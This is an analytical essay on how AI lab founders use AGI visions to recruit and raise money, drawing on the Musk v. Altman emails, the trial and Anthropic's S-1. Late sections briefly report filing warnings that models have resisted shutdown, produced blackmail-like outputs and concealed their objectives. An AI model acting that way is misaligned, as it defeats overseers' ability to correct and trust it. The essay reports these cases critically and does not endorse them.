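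Barkett uses the term *qualified acknowledgment* for admitting a problem and immediately making it part of an optimistic story. Altman's treatment of jobs is a clear example. He expects significant changes in the labour market, then writes "I have no fear that we'll run out of things to do" and points out that nobody today wishes they were a lamplighter. He also warns that if AI stays scarce, people will fight wars over it and it will mostly serve the rich. His remedy is more chips and energy, which OpenAI already needed. Axios' *Altman's hazy AI utopia* (2024) noted that he did not try to answer the fear that a superintelligent AI could turn on its creators.

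Amodei expects AI eventually to become so capable and cheap that the present economic system stops making sense, and he admits he has no clear answer to this problem. He also says at the start that he is describing a world in which "everything goes right", and that he will probably keep talking mostly about risks. Readers therefore can't infer much from this essay about how seriously he takes the dangers it leaves out.

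The last operation, *implicit indispensability*, is to describe a future that people can't reach without the company while hardly mentioning the company. Amodei closes with "We have the opportunity to play some small role in making it real". His "we" could mean Anthropic, the industry or everyone, and Barkett thinks this ambiguity helps the labs. Altman's essay is a better example. He writes that "humanity discovered an algorithm" and that "we" dedicated increasing resources to it, but that "we" was mostly a handful of companies.

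One point against this reading is that Amodei's main example of AI transforming biology is AlphaFold, made by his competitor Google DeepMind, and he ends with a tribute to its Nobel-winning creators. That makes frontier AI look indispensable, but not Anthropic in particular. Altman has been blunter in conversation. According to Fortune (2025), when the podcaster Theo Von asked him in July 2025 about slowing down, he described a race. He said that if OpenAI did not move quickly, someone else would, and the people most mindful of AI's consequences might lose control of it.

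Three of the four operations appear in both essays, with exceptions, and self-exemption appears only in Amodei's. Barkett's larger conclusion assumes that competitors have reasons to differ, so their similarity must come from their shared position. But Altman and Amodei have more in common than their position. They once worked at the same company, and Amodei had time to read Altman's essay before publishing his own. Axios traces Silicon Valley's visions of limitless abundance partly to Iain M. Banks's "Culture" novels, and Amodei discusses one of them in his conclusion. Barkett accepts that imitation and market pressure may explain part of the resemblance. A stronger test would include optimistic essays by scientists or politicians who don't run AI labs. If the same operations appeared there, they would be features of the genre rather than specific to the labs.

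The timing of Altman's essay also raised suspicions. Axios pointed out that OpenAI was reportedly about to close a funding round of around $6 billion, at a valuation of roughly $150 billion. It thought Altman was telling investors to stop worrying about the next quarter because the eventual payoff would be so large. That may be right, but OpenAI raises money so often that it will publish many things shortly before a funding round.

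### Vague promises and their amplifiers

Altman predicted that superintelligence might arrive in "a few thousand days" and added that it might take longer. Counting from the date of his essay, two thousand days end in March 2030 and five thousand in mid-2038. This imprecision fits Belsunces Gonçalves's theory of deep hype, which holds that a technology with vague uses appeals to many kinds of backer and can survive a disappointment by being given a new aim, whereas a narrowly defined product such as insulin has a harder time recovering from failure. Losey remarks that Altman's opening predictions cover a couple of decades, so nobody will remember them if they fail, and he can remind everyone if they come true.

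The theory fits Amodei less well. He defines powerful AI by a list of abilities, including being smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and working alone on tasks that take weeks. He thought it could come as early as 2026, a claim readers can check. His medical predictions are harder to check, because the five to ten years he gives for them start only when such a system exists.

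Company leaders don't spread these visions alone. For Bareis (2026), in *Ask Me Anything*, the promotion of ChatGPT and its competitors was a joint production by companies, famous technologists and the press. Bareis examined the websites of six chatbots, statements by 17 prominent figures, and 86 *New York Times* articles from November 2022 to August 2024. The study identifies four ingredients:

- companies presented chatbots as sources of knowledge, as in ChatGPT's invitation to "Ask me anything";
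- users and journalists were alarmed and fascinated by the chatbots' eerie behaviour;
- the press staged a battle between technology giants;
- public figures talked of apocalypse or salvation.

Bareis found that the *Times* described AI as a battle more often than the chief executives did. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told the newspaper that he sometimes worried when people used the word "race". So some of the rivalry that recruits and investors hear about comes from journalists.

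Bareis is less convincing about motives. The study defines hype as, among other things, exaggerated and implausible. Bareis says that those who spread it do not care whether it is true, but websites and articles can't establish that. The 17 figures also include Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher who warned the US Senate about the technology and was not selling a chatbot.

### Beyond OpenAI and Anthropic

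Barkett suggests extending the comparison to Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Demis Hassabis long described DeepMind's purpose as solving intelligence and then using it to solve everything else. More recently he has suggested that AI could help end all disease within about a decade. DeepMind belongs to Google and does not sell its own shares to outside investors, so fundraising alone can't explain visions on this scale. But DeepMind still has to recruit researchers and justify its budget to its parent company.

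Mark Zuckerberg's letter on "personal superintelligence", published on July 30, 2025, only partly fits Barkett's pattern. Zuckerberg said superintelligence was in sight and wrote little about its risks. But he openly promoted Meta instead of speaking only of humanity. He praised the company's resources and its reach to billions of users, and contrasted it with others in the industry who, he said, wanted to automate all valuable work and leave people living on handouts. The letter appeared on the day Meta reported its quarterly results, while the company was trying to hire its rivals' researchers, so investors and those researchers were obvious audiences besides the public.

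Liang Wenfeng, founder of the Chinese lab DeepSeek, also recruits with a purpose, but a more modest one. In a July 2024 interview with the Chinese business outlet 36Kr, he said that AGI was the goal and that the hardest problems attract the best people. He looked for passion and curiosity, and thought many of his researchers cared more about research than money. He also wanted Chinese companies to contribute original technology instead of following others. His hedge fund paid for the lab, and he had no immediate plans to raise outside money. His account suggests that a lab can attract staff with something other than pay without promising to save the world, though this is again an employer describing his own staff.

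### Is AGI a sales pitch?

In 2025 the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the industry, argued that labs had made the promise of imminent AGI "central to their sales pitch for investment". If AGI is always said to be close, more spending on computing power always seems justified, and present faults and costs seem temporary. AI Now also argued that warnings of extinction promote AI systems by making them sound all-powerful, even when the speaker wants to slow their development.

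Hanna and Bender (2025) argue in *The Myth of AGI* that the term "AGI" means whatever suits the people using it. They compare the OpenAI Charter's definition with Zuckerberg's remark that he has no "one-sentence, pithy definition". Their best evidence is a leaked agreement in which Microsoft and OpenAI defined AGI as a system that could generate $100 billion in profit. OpenAI was therefore using the same term for something meant to benefit humanity and for a commercial threshold.

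The critics make a good case that AGI talk is useful to the people raising money. But this doesn't show that they talk about AGI for that reason, that investors would have paid less without it, or that the claims are false. AI Now also cites a 2025 survey of nearly 500 AI researchers, 76 per cent of whom thought that scaling up existing methods was unlikely to produce AGI, but models have improved greatly since then.

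Defenders of the labs reply that their leaders held these views before they had anything to sell. In February 2015, Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. OpenAI's founding announcement, which AI Now itself quotes, came out seven years before ChatGPT. Marketing AI Institute's *What Sam Altman Knows About AI’s Future That You Don’t* points to "Moore's Law for Everything", an essay Altman published 20 months before ChatGPT. That essay is weaker evidence, because by then OpenAI had taken $1 billion from Microsoft and was selling access to its models. Altman's recollections in a magazine profile, *Does Sam Altman Know What He’s Creating?*, are weaker still, because he gave the interview as the head of a famous AI company. He remembers fearing as a younger adult that AI would colonise the universe and leave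 humans behind in the solar system.

The 2015 texts show that the beliefs came before the products. But OpenAI needed donors and researchers from its first day, so it always had people to persuade. Hanna and Bender note that Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, used to lead chants of "Feel the AGI!" around the office. They present this as a sign of mysticism, but it is also better evidence of sincerity than the 2015 texts, because his audience was his own colleagues.

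Altman's tone has changed a great deal, and early belief does not explain why. In 2023 he called the transition to superintelligence perhaps the most important, hopeful and scary project in human history. By September 2024 he was promising "massive prosperity". In *Three Observations*, a 2025 essay, he compared AI with the transistor and said that life would go on much the same in the short run. That June he published an essay about a "gentle singularity". One commentator, in *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public*, guessed that he had seen new polling in which only 17 per cent of Americans viewed AI positively. Altman may instead have changed his mind about the dangers. One would need to read what he and other founders wrote to each other to find out whether they chose their words with recruits and investors in mind.

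## What founders wrote in private about recruiting and money

Elon Musk sued OpenAI and its leaders in 2024, accusing them of betraying the non-profit mission he had helped to fund. Filings in the case, Musk v. Altman, made several years of the founders' messages public, and OpenAI released more in its defence. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* arranges both sets by date, from Altman's first proposal in May 2015 to Musk's complaint in October 2022 about OpenAI's $20 billion valuation.

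The messages show how the founders discussed hiring and money among themselves, but lawyers on both sides chose them to support their arguments about what OpenAI owed Musk, and some passages are redacted. They also come from only one company, and most were written before it had anything to sell. Nothing comparable is public from the founding of Anthropic or DeepMind, so it is hard to tell whether OpenAI's founders were unusual.

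### Altman's first proposal

On May 25, 2015, Altman, who then ran the startup investor Y Combinator, wrote to Musk that he thought it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" that could attract many of the top 50 or so researchers. A non-profit would hold the technology for the world, while the staff would get "startup-like compensation if it works". Musk replied that it was probably worth a conversation.

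The race argument therefore came before the company. Altman was also using it to pitch a rich man who feared both AI and Google's lead in it.

A month later he sent Musk details, and Musk agreed to everything. He wrote that safety should be "a first-class requirement" and that five people, including himself, Musk and Bill Gates, would decide how to use the technology. Researchers would get shares in Y Combinator's startups. He thought this would remove some of the conflict of interest, because their wealth would not depend on what they built. He told Musk that even his public support would help with recruiting. He also advised holding back a letter on AI regulation until the lab was under way, because he suspected more people would support it then.

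In November, Altman added that the bylaws would require the board's consent before OpenAI released any technology that might endanger humanity, and that employment contracts would mention this rule. He seems to have taken the danger seriously, since these plans would have limited what the lab could do. Musk questioned the structure and thought an ordinary company with a parallel non-profit would probably be better.

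### Writing the launch announcement

Greg Brockman, an OpenAI co-founder and now its president, sent Musk a draft of the launch announcement on November 22. He thought the most important thing was for the message to appeal to researchers, "or at least the subset we want to hire". He wanted to shift the conversation towards a win for humanity rather than for any one company, and he considered this the best way to become a leading research institution.

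Musk suggested one version of the announcement for the general public and a more detailed one for recruits. Altman and Brockman had planned to raise $100 million, which Musk thought would sound "hopeless" compared with what Google and Facebook were spending. He proposed announcing a $1 billion commitment and promised to cover whatever others did not. OpenAI announced $1 billion, but *OpenAI and Elon Musk* (OpenAI, 2024) reports that the non-profit had raised less than $45 million from him and more than $90 million from other donors, in total roughly a seventh of the announced sum.

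On December 8, Musk sent Altman a new opening for the announcement. "The whole point of this release is to attract top talent," he wrote. In the draft, he admitted that the pay was low compared with other offers, and hoped that the goal and the structure would matter most "to the best in the field". Economists call this kind of trade between pay and a job's other attractions a compensating differential. Altman kept the passage in his revision, but the published version described the work as difficult and did not mention the low pay.

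### Competing with DeepMind for researchers

Altman wrote to Musk on December 11, the day OpenAI launched, that DeepMind was about to make "massive counteroffers" to everyone who had agreed to join. He proposed raising each person's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. He thought the mission motivated all of them, but a raise would show that OpenAI meant to take care of them. About an hour later he reported that the recruits felt great and were saying that DeepMind did not have "do the right thing" on its side. His account of what they said is second-hand, and he was reassuring his main backer. The day after the launch, OpenAI raised the founding team's salaries from $175,000 to $275,000 and asked each of them for a personal promise to ignore counteroffers.

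In February 2016, Brockman asked Musk for guidance on pay and listed what several researchers were earning or could earn elsewhere. The founding team also received Y Combinator stock, worth roughly $260,000 at the discount rate he used.

| Researcher | Annual pay or offer elsewhere | OpenAI's terms in February 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| John Schulman | $250,000 from DeepMind, which he thought he could raise to $300,000 | $275,000 plus stock |
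| Wojciech Zaremba | About $1.25 million from Facebook's AI lab, offered verbally | $275,000 plus stock |
| Ian Goodfellow | $765,000 at Google, mostly in stock | $275,000 plus stock |
| Andrew Tulloch | $800,000 at Facebook, much of it in stock | $175,000 plus a target bonus of $125,000 |

OpenAI's first researchers gave up very different amounts of money to work there. Schulman gave up little or nothing if the stock was worth what Brockman thought, while Zaremba turned down more than twice what OpenAI was paying him. It would therefore be misleading to say in general that they took a pay cut for the mission.

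Tulloch was close to accepting but worried about the size of the pay cut. Brockman asked whether to hold firm and tell him to come only if he was excited enough to take it. That would have used low pay to screen for commitment, as the theory of motivated workers suggests an employer can. Musk preferred to pay more, warning that without the world's best people OpenAI would "get whipped by Deepmind". He said DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be really bad news. Brockman agreed to pay more, so fear of a rival had made OpenAI less willing to rely on its mission to hold down pay. Tulloch still stayed at Facebook. Goodfellow joined in March, and OpenAI's 2016 tax return lists more than $800,000 in pay for him and about $1.9 million for Sutskever.

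The mission may still have helped OpenAI compete for people it would otherwise have lost. In January 2018, Brockman, who was defending his record, told Musk that OpenAI was losing people, "but pretty much only on comp". If he was right, the mission and the colleagues were attractive enough that pay was the main obstacle.

### Openness "for recruitment purposes"

On January 2, 2016, Musk forwarded his co-founders an email from someone whose name is redacted. The writer complained that OpenAI's leaders were praising open-source AI in interviews, and warned that sharing the technology might make the world less safe. Sutskever replied within an hour and discussed a "hard takeoff", in which AI suddenly becomes far more capable. He argued that if safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything would make it easy for someone unscrupulous with a lot of hardware to build the unsafe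 kind.

Sutskever concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He said the "Open" in its name meant that everyone should benefit from AI, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He added that sharing everything was "definitely the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term for recruitment purposes", and Musk answered "Yup".

OpenAI quoted this exchange in 2024 to show that Musk had accepted less openness. In the main text, it ended the quotation just before the bracketed remark about recruitment, although a note pointed to the full email.

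Sutskever's message shows more plainly than any other that a founder valued a public principle for its effect on hiring. But that principle was openness, and his reason for giving it up later was safety. He did not suggest that the promise to benefit humanity was a recruiting device.

OpenAI was also willing to say publicly that its openness might end. In March 2016, a fact-checker for *Wired* asked Brockman whether OpenAI was giving away all its research. Brockman drafted a reply, which Musk approved, saying that this was best for the world in the short term but might not be later, for instance if a technology was dangerous. The reply did not mention recruitment, so a researcher attracted by open publication could have learned from it that the openness might be temporary, but not that OpenAI's chief scientist saw it as a way to recruit researchers.

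### The 2017 dispute over profit and control

By the summer of 2017 the founders had decided they needed far more computing power. Sutskever wrote to Musk and Brockman on July 12 that OpenAI should go from 600 to 5,000 GPUs, the chips used to train AI, as soon as possible. He thought spending would have to grow exponentially and that AGI could ultimately be built with less than $10 billion in hardware. The next day, Brockman told Shivon Zilis, a go-between with Musk, that Musk now doubted a non-profit was the right structure, and that he and Sutskever agreed. A week later Musk sent them an article about China's ambitions in AI, calling it "another reason to change course". Brockman proposed becoming a for-profit company in 2018 and a government project at an unspecified later date.

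They then fell out over who would control the company. Musk wanted more than half the shares and initial control of the board, though he expected his control to shrink quickly. On September 20, Sutskever and Brockman wrote to Musk and Altman that this arrangement could give Musk "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They reminded him that OpenAI's purpose was to avoid an AGI dictatorship. They also asked Altman why he cared so much about being chief executive and whether AGI was really his main motivation. Nine minutes later, Musk told them either to leave or to continue as a non-profit, and said he would stop funding OpenAI until they committed to stay. Altman wrote the next day that he remained enthusiastic about the non-profit structure.

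Sutskever and Brockman were risking their most important donor over a question that would matter only if AGI arrived. They would have had little reason to do that if AGI were merely a slogan to them. But in the same letter they gave an unusually direct account of their own motivated reasoning. They admitted that they had let "the idea of financial return 2-3 years down the line" drive their decisions, and that they had not pressed Musk on control because they thought the equity they expected was good enough.

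Donors also gave OpenAI a financial reason to remain a non-profit. Zilis told Musk on September 22 that Holden Karnofsky, who ran the foundation Open Philanthropy, disliked the planned change and might give substantially more if OpenAI dropped it. Altman had mentioned $100 million. Brockman and Sutskever believed OpenAI could raise hundreds of millions in donations with a determined effort, while Altman was confident only of tens of millions.

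In January 2018 the founders considered selling digital tokens to raise money. Altman told Musk that members of the safety team had "a lot of concerns" and that he wanted to consult the whole staff. Ten days later Musk refused to support the plan because he thought it would destroy OpenAI's credibility. Brockman replied that the others had moved toward the same view. The staff's objections may have contributed to that change, but the emails do not show how much.

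Musk also wrote that OpenAI was on "a path of certain failure" against Google, and soon argued that only Tesla could fund a serious competitor. He left the board in February 2018. About a year later, OpenAI set up the capped-profit arm.

### What the trial added

The trial opened in Oakland, California, in late April 2026. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, began by quoting OpenAI's founding mission to the jury, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. Musk was accusing his co-founders of betraying that mission. The Verge's exhibit list, *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman*, concluded that Musk had largely drafted it. He had helped write it to recruit his co-founders and others.

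Brockman testified that the non-profit mission had given OpenAI "moral high ground" over competitors such as DeepMind, according to *Greg Brockman Defends $30B OpenAI Stake*. He also disclosed that his stake was worth nearly $30 billion and that he had invested none of his own money, AP reported in *OpenAI president discloses his stake in the company is worth $30B* (2026). His wealth in 2026 is poor evidence of his motives in 2015, when the plan was to keep researchers' rewards separate from what they built.

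Brockman's private journal is better evidence, because he wrote it at the time. The Next Web reported that he had aspired to $1 billion, and that the judge cited his entries when she refused to dismiss the case. In November 2017, two months after he and Sutskever told Zilis that they wanted to continue as a non-profit, he wrote that it would be wrong "to steal the non-profit" from Musk by converting it without him, and called doing so "pretty morally bankrupt". In the passage quoted in *How Elon Musk left OpenAI, according to Greg Brockman*, he also wrote that Musk would correctly say they had not been honest about still wanting a for-profit.

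Brockman told the court that converting without Musk would have served the mission, but that he would have found it hard to look at himself in the mirror, according to *OpenAI Co-Founder Greg Brockman Defends Company's For-Profit Pivot*. The journal supports Musk's complaint that his co-founders misled him about the company's structure. It is weaker evidence that they didn't believe in the mission, since a person can deceive a donor for a cause he believes in. It is also unclear how much money the assurance brought in, because OpenAI maintains that Musk had withheld funding during the negotiations.

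Altman testified that Musk had wanted both to profit from OpenAI and to control it, as reported in Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). Musk told the court that he did not oppose for-profit AI companies, only turning a non-profit into one, which he called "having your cake and eating it too", according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI*. His 2017 emails complicate this objection, because they show that he supported a for-profit when he expected to control it.

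On May 18, after two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors found that Musk had sued too late. The jury was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its finding the same day, OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported. The Decoder (2026) noted that the jurors answered only questions about the time limits, so the verdict does not settle whether OpenAI abandoned its mission or used it to win donations and staff. Musk called the outcome a "calendar technicality" and announced an appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. No ruling on the appeal had emerged by early December 2026.

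### A tool or a belief

Brockman's email to Musk of January 31, 2018, supports both readings of the founders' conduct. "Our biggest tool is the moral high ground," he wrote, and to keep it OpenAI had to try its best to remain a non-profit, give governments unbiased advice, and let other researchers see it as providing a public good. This list is partly about managing OpenAI's reputation, but Brockman also called for more work on safety, in place of the "fig leaf" Musk had noticed at other institutions, and wrote that OpenAI was not willing to destroy the world in a race. He wrote "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies" to Musk, who was demanding faster progress against Google.

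The emails fit best with founders who believed AGI was coming and dangerous, and who treated openness, legal form and pay as means they could change. They gave up the non-profit structure when donations fell short. But in 2017 they refused Musk's terms, which would have secured his money, and gave the mission as their reason. If the mission had been only a tool, they should have dropped its demands whenever these made it harder to raise money, though wanting to keep power for themselves would also explain the refusal. Even if the founders were sincere, a recruit or donor had limited reassurance, because the parts of the promise they were willing to change were the parts an outsider could check.

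Brockman also told Musk that when he and Sutskever talked to possible backers, they could persuade reputable people that AGI might arrive within ten years. Some of those people were willing to donate, he said, but there was a "very large appetite for investments". The founders had first used this vision to recruit researchers to a non-profit, and it was now attracting people who wanted a return.

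## What labs tell investors

When OpenAI set up its for-profit arm in March 2019, it capped the earliest backers' returns at 100 times their investment and said it expected lower caps in later rounds. Someone who put in $10 million could receive up to $1 billion, and the non-profit would keep anything beyond that. By setting the cap so high, OpenAI also signalled to investors how large it thought their returns could be.

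In its operating agreement, OpenAI advised investors to view their investment "in the spirit of a donation", since they might lose all of it and nobody could be sure what role money would play after AGI. In May 2019 Altman told an audience in San Francisco that OpenAI had never earned any revenue and had no idea how it would. He had made investors a "soft promise" to build a generally intelligent system and then ask it how to earn them a return. When people laughed, he said he actually believed it.

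OpenAI's first investors gave up little by accepting a cap of 100 times their investment, because a return that large was so unlikely. Later investors were less willing to accept a cap. In October 2024 they put $6.6 billion into OpenAI at a valuation of $157 billion, on terms that let them ask for their money back if the company did not restructure within two years. OpenAI abolished the cap a year later.

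### The Microsoft contract

Microsoft bought rights to use OpenAI's technology, but the contract excluded AGI, and OpenAI's non-profit board would decide when the company had built it. These terms were meant to keep the most powerful systems under the non-profit's control, but Microsoft could lose access just as its investment succeeded. The leaked definition of AGI that Hanna and Bender criticise, a system able to generate $100 billion in profit, makes more sense in this setting because it protected Microsoft against a board that declared AGI early.

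In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. Microsoft kept its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including models built after AGI. OpenAI would keep sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel confirmed AGI. In April 2026 they changed the terms again. OpenAI's payments now run until 2030 whatever its technology achieves, up to a fixed total, and Microsoft's licence is no longer exclusive.

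Microsoft and OpenAI gradually replaced AGI in their agreements with dates and sums of money, possibly because neither wanted to stake billions on a word that nobody can define. Microsoft probably considered AGI at least possible, since it spent years negotiating over it.

### A pitch deck and a company without a product

In April 2023 TechCrunch reported on a document that Anthropic was using to raise money. The company planned to build a model ten times as capable as the best available at the time and expected to spend $1 billion on it over 18 months. It told investors that such models could begin to automate large parts of the economy, and that the companies training the best ones in 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles".

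This is the rivalry version of the vision, rewritten for investors. The danger is now that they will miss the last chance to invest in a winner, and the authoritarian state is no longer mentioned. A month earlier, in "Core Views on AI Safety", Anthropic had told the public that it held back its first Claude model in 2022 because it did not want to speed up AI progress. The two texts are compatible, since a lab that believes the race argument would want both caution and a lead, but someone who read only one would have had a lopsided picture of the company.

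The prediction has been only partly right. The group of leading labs is still small, but its members keep overtaking one another. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic had a rough third quarter in 2026 because customers disliked several of its models and OpenAI's Astra was impressive.

Safe Superintelligence comes closest to showing how much money a lab can raise on a vision alone. Ilya Sutskever founded it with two colleagues in June 2024, after leaving OpenAI, and promised to sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence. It raised $1 billion that September at a reported valuation of $5 billion. By April 2025, with about 20 employees and no product, it had raised another $2 billion at a $32 billion valuation.

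With no revenue to support it, that price rested entirely on expectations, though not necessarily expectations of superintelligence. Sutskever had helped to create the methods behind modern AI, and investors might have backed him whatever he proposed to build. They could also have hoped the company would be sold. Meta tried to buy it in 2025 and, when that failed, hired one of its co-founders.

### What a public filing changes

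Investors can sue a private company for fraud over a pitch deck, but they generally have to prove that it deceived them knowingly or recklessly. The rules for an S-1 are stricter. Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy the shares can sue over a false statement of an important fact or a misleading omission, without proving intent. Directors and the banks that sell the shares are liable too, unless they can show they checked the contents with reasonable care.

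A few weeks before Anthropic filed, The State of AI, an online publication, argued that the company had been able to discuss existential risk for five years with unusually few consequences, and that doing so had helped set its products apart. Now, it said, officers and directors would have to sign their names to an account of that risk.

Courts treat an honest opinion that turns out wrong differently from a false statement of fact, and they dismiss vague optimism as something no reasonable investor relies on. This gives a company considerable freedom to make very optimistic predictions, provided it writes "we believe" and does believe them. Companies also have a legal reason to disclose more risks, because a company that has warned of something is harder to sue when it happens. A warning in an S-1 therefore doesn't show that the company thinks the event is likely.

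### The future in Anthropic's S-1

Anthropic opens the SEC filing for its share sale with a letter from its founders. They call AI one of the most consequential technologies in history and write that it could cure cancer, Alzheimer's disease and heart disease (Turner, 2026, *Anthropic is not pitching Normal Technology*). They also mention that Claude has already been used to discover a molecular machine that might be useful for editing genes. The company expects abundant AI to transform every sector of the economy more than industrialisation, electricity, semiconductors and the internet did, according to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026). It also uses the term "transformative AI" and describes an era in which such AI has "tremendous and potentially decisive influence" (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*).

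Amodei continued the theme in Anthropic's *roadshow*, the meetings where a company presents itself to investors before it sells shares. He pitched an "age of miracles", according to *Anthropic IPO set to price at the top of its range* (Dina, 2026).

The founders' letter also says that AI has very large *externalities*, meaning effects on people who neither buy nor sell it, and that guarding against the harmful ones conflicts somewhat with "the natural incentives of a for-profit company". Most prospectuses would not include such an admission. Turner takes it as a sign that the founders do not regard AI as a normal technology. The admission also prepares investors for a company that may sometimes turn down profit, and for a structure that prevents shareholders from objecting.

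### Recursive self-improvement as a business plan

Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that Anthropic's core business plan is "closing the loop", or *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. In his reading, Anthropic also tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to achieve this.

Anthropic lists the same process among its risks. Claude writes a large and growing share of the company's code and does more and more of its research, including safety research. Nolan quotes a warning that misaligned behaviour inside the company could undermine that work or introduce flaws into future models. Some models have become better at concealing their objectives, and Anthropic's ability to measure how well they are aligned "may decline as a result". *Anthropic's IPO statement* (Carpenter, 2026) quotes further warnings from the company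 that errors could compound from one generation of Claude to the next, and that it might not notice a sharp acceleration in its own progress until afterwards.

In these passages, Anthropic gives investors a commercial version of the race argument. It says that it must automate its research to survive, and that doing so may leave it less able to tell whether its models are safe. It therefore has a reason to keep automating even if its safety measurements become less reliable. The S-1 is stronger evidence of this than the 2023 deck, because Anthropic would be liable for describing a strategy it did not intend to follow. But the S-1 does not show whether Anthropic would continue. Mowshowitz thinks it made clear that, apart from letting outside evaluators work inside the company, Anthropic would slow down only if the rest of the industry did too.

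### Who can vote

Anthropic separates ownership from control more sharply than most companies. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes five classes of shares, three of which carry votes but no claim on profits.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public and other investors | One per share | Yes |
| N | Mostly strategic business partners | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
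| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders, which holds a single share | 50.1 per cent of the total on matters put to stockholders generally | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

The Long-Term Benefit Trust's trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic, and their task is to help it balance profit against its public purpose. On paper, the trust controls the board and the founders control nearly everything else. Mowshowitz notes that the founders and employees can overrule the trust if they act together. Fortune reported that the founders' control ends once their holding company has had fewer than three of them in it for 90 days. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic after that, but he sees its role as good corporate governance, with no special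 focus on AI safety.

Outside shareholders have very little say in Anthropic's decisions. Amazon and Google were set to own more than a quarter of the company, according to Dina, but strategic partners mostly hold shares without votes. This protects the mission from shareholders who want higher profits, but it is less clear whether anything protects it from the founders. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that Anthropic's trust was weak and that fundraising and competition drove the company's decisions more than its formal safety governance did.

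Ortutay spoke to two academics about Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, said the directors of such a company have more freedom to refuse a high takeover offer. He gave the example of Twitter, whose directors might have thought Elon Musk the wrong owner but would have breached their duty to shareholders by refusing so high a bid. Sarah Kreps of Cornell said the real test would come when the public benefit became costly. Anthropic has promised at least 5 per cent of its stock to a public benefit fund, and its founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth, but neither promise determines what the company would do if profit and public benefit conflicted.

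If employees can use their shares to help the founders overrule the trust, its independence depends partly on what the people the company recruits care about, and Amodei already doubts newer recruits' motives for joining. Employees also own ordinary shares and could sell a tenth of them on the first day of trading.

Anthropic also has commercial reasons to worry about its people. Mowshowitz covers the filing's discussion of staff under the heading "Anthropic Is Nothing Without Its People", adapting a slogan that OpenAI's employees used in 2023 when its board dismissed Altman. Revenue per employee rose from $1.4 million in September 2025 to more than $6.6 million a year later, according to the Chinese business site Huxiu's *Anthropic递交338页S-1招股书 拟纳斯达克上市冲刺美国AI第一股* (2026). Nolan also found that the filing lists Amodei's personal reputation as a risk factor. This is sensible to disclose, because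 recruits like Vendrov may join Anthropic because they trust its leaders.

### How candid is the filing?

Six weeks before the S-1 appeared, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) included a set of joke risk factors. One put the company's potential market at up to $126 trillion, "coincidentally, global GDP". Some financial writers found the real filing almost as strange. Nolan called its risk disclosures, which fill about 94 of roughly 300 pages, perhaps the wildest ever from a company about to go public. In *Understanding Anthropic*, Hobart (2026) highlighted a passage on models that have tried to resist being shut down and produced outputs resembling blackmail.

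Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic played down the danger in its filing. The filing mentions existential risk briefly and only in the passive voice, and treats most alignment problems as ordinary engineering difficulties. He thinks Anthropic wanted credit for a grand mission while sounding as much as possible like a normal company.

The wording supports this complaint. The founders write "we believe" when they describe cures and growth. They begin the sentence on extinction with "Concerns have been raised both within our organization and by other researchers", then write that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" without proper safeguards. In that sentence they give no probability and do not say whether the company shares the concern. Amodei has publicly put the chance of AI destroying humanity at between 10 and 25 per cent. In September, Evan Hubinger, who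 leads Anthropic's alignment science, wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", and that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. An investor who read only the sentence on extinction would not guess that such senior people held these views.

Anthropic is much franker about what its models have already done, even when this doesn't help sell them. ABC News quotes it as saying that its most capable models have shown abilities that could meaningfully help someone trying to make chemical or biological weapons. It concedes that people have got around its safeguards and may do so again. It also warns that no single insurer, and possibly not even the whole insurance industry, could cover the harm from a catastrophic incident.

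The two sides are making different comparisons. The risk section is extreme compared with other prospectuses, but mild compared with what Anthropic's leaders say elsewhere. The lawyers probably contributed to both results. They had good reason to list every harm that might lead to a lawsuit, but little reason to estimate the odds of a harm that would leave no one alive to sue.

Others object that a prospectus is written for investors. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, traces the prospectus to the railway manias and proposes a second document for AI companies, covering the risks to everyone else. DMNews' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026) argues that the warning exists because securities law protects people who buy shares, while nobody consulted the rest of the public. This fairly describes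 the purpose of an S-1, so we can't judge from the filing how thoroughly Anthropic has considered harms that would not affect its share price.

### Safety as a selling point

Anthropic also presents safety to investors as good business. The roadshow video it put on its website for the share sale has a chapter on "frontier and safety research" just before one on the drug company Bristol Myers Squibb. Other chapters cover the consulting firm Accenture and the insurer AIG. Such customers handle confidential data and answer to regulators, so they have reason to pay for a model that resists hackers and follows instructions. Daniela Amodei told a WIRED event in December 2025 that no customer asks for a less safe product. She compared publishing reports on the failures of Anthropic's models to a carmaker publishing its crash tests.

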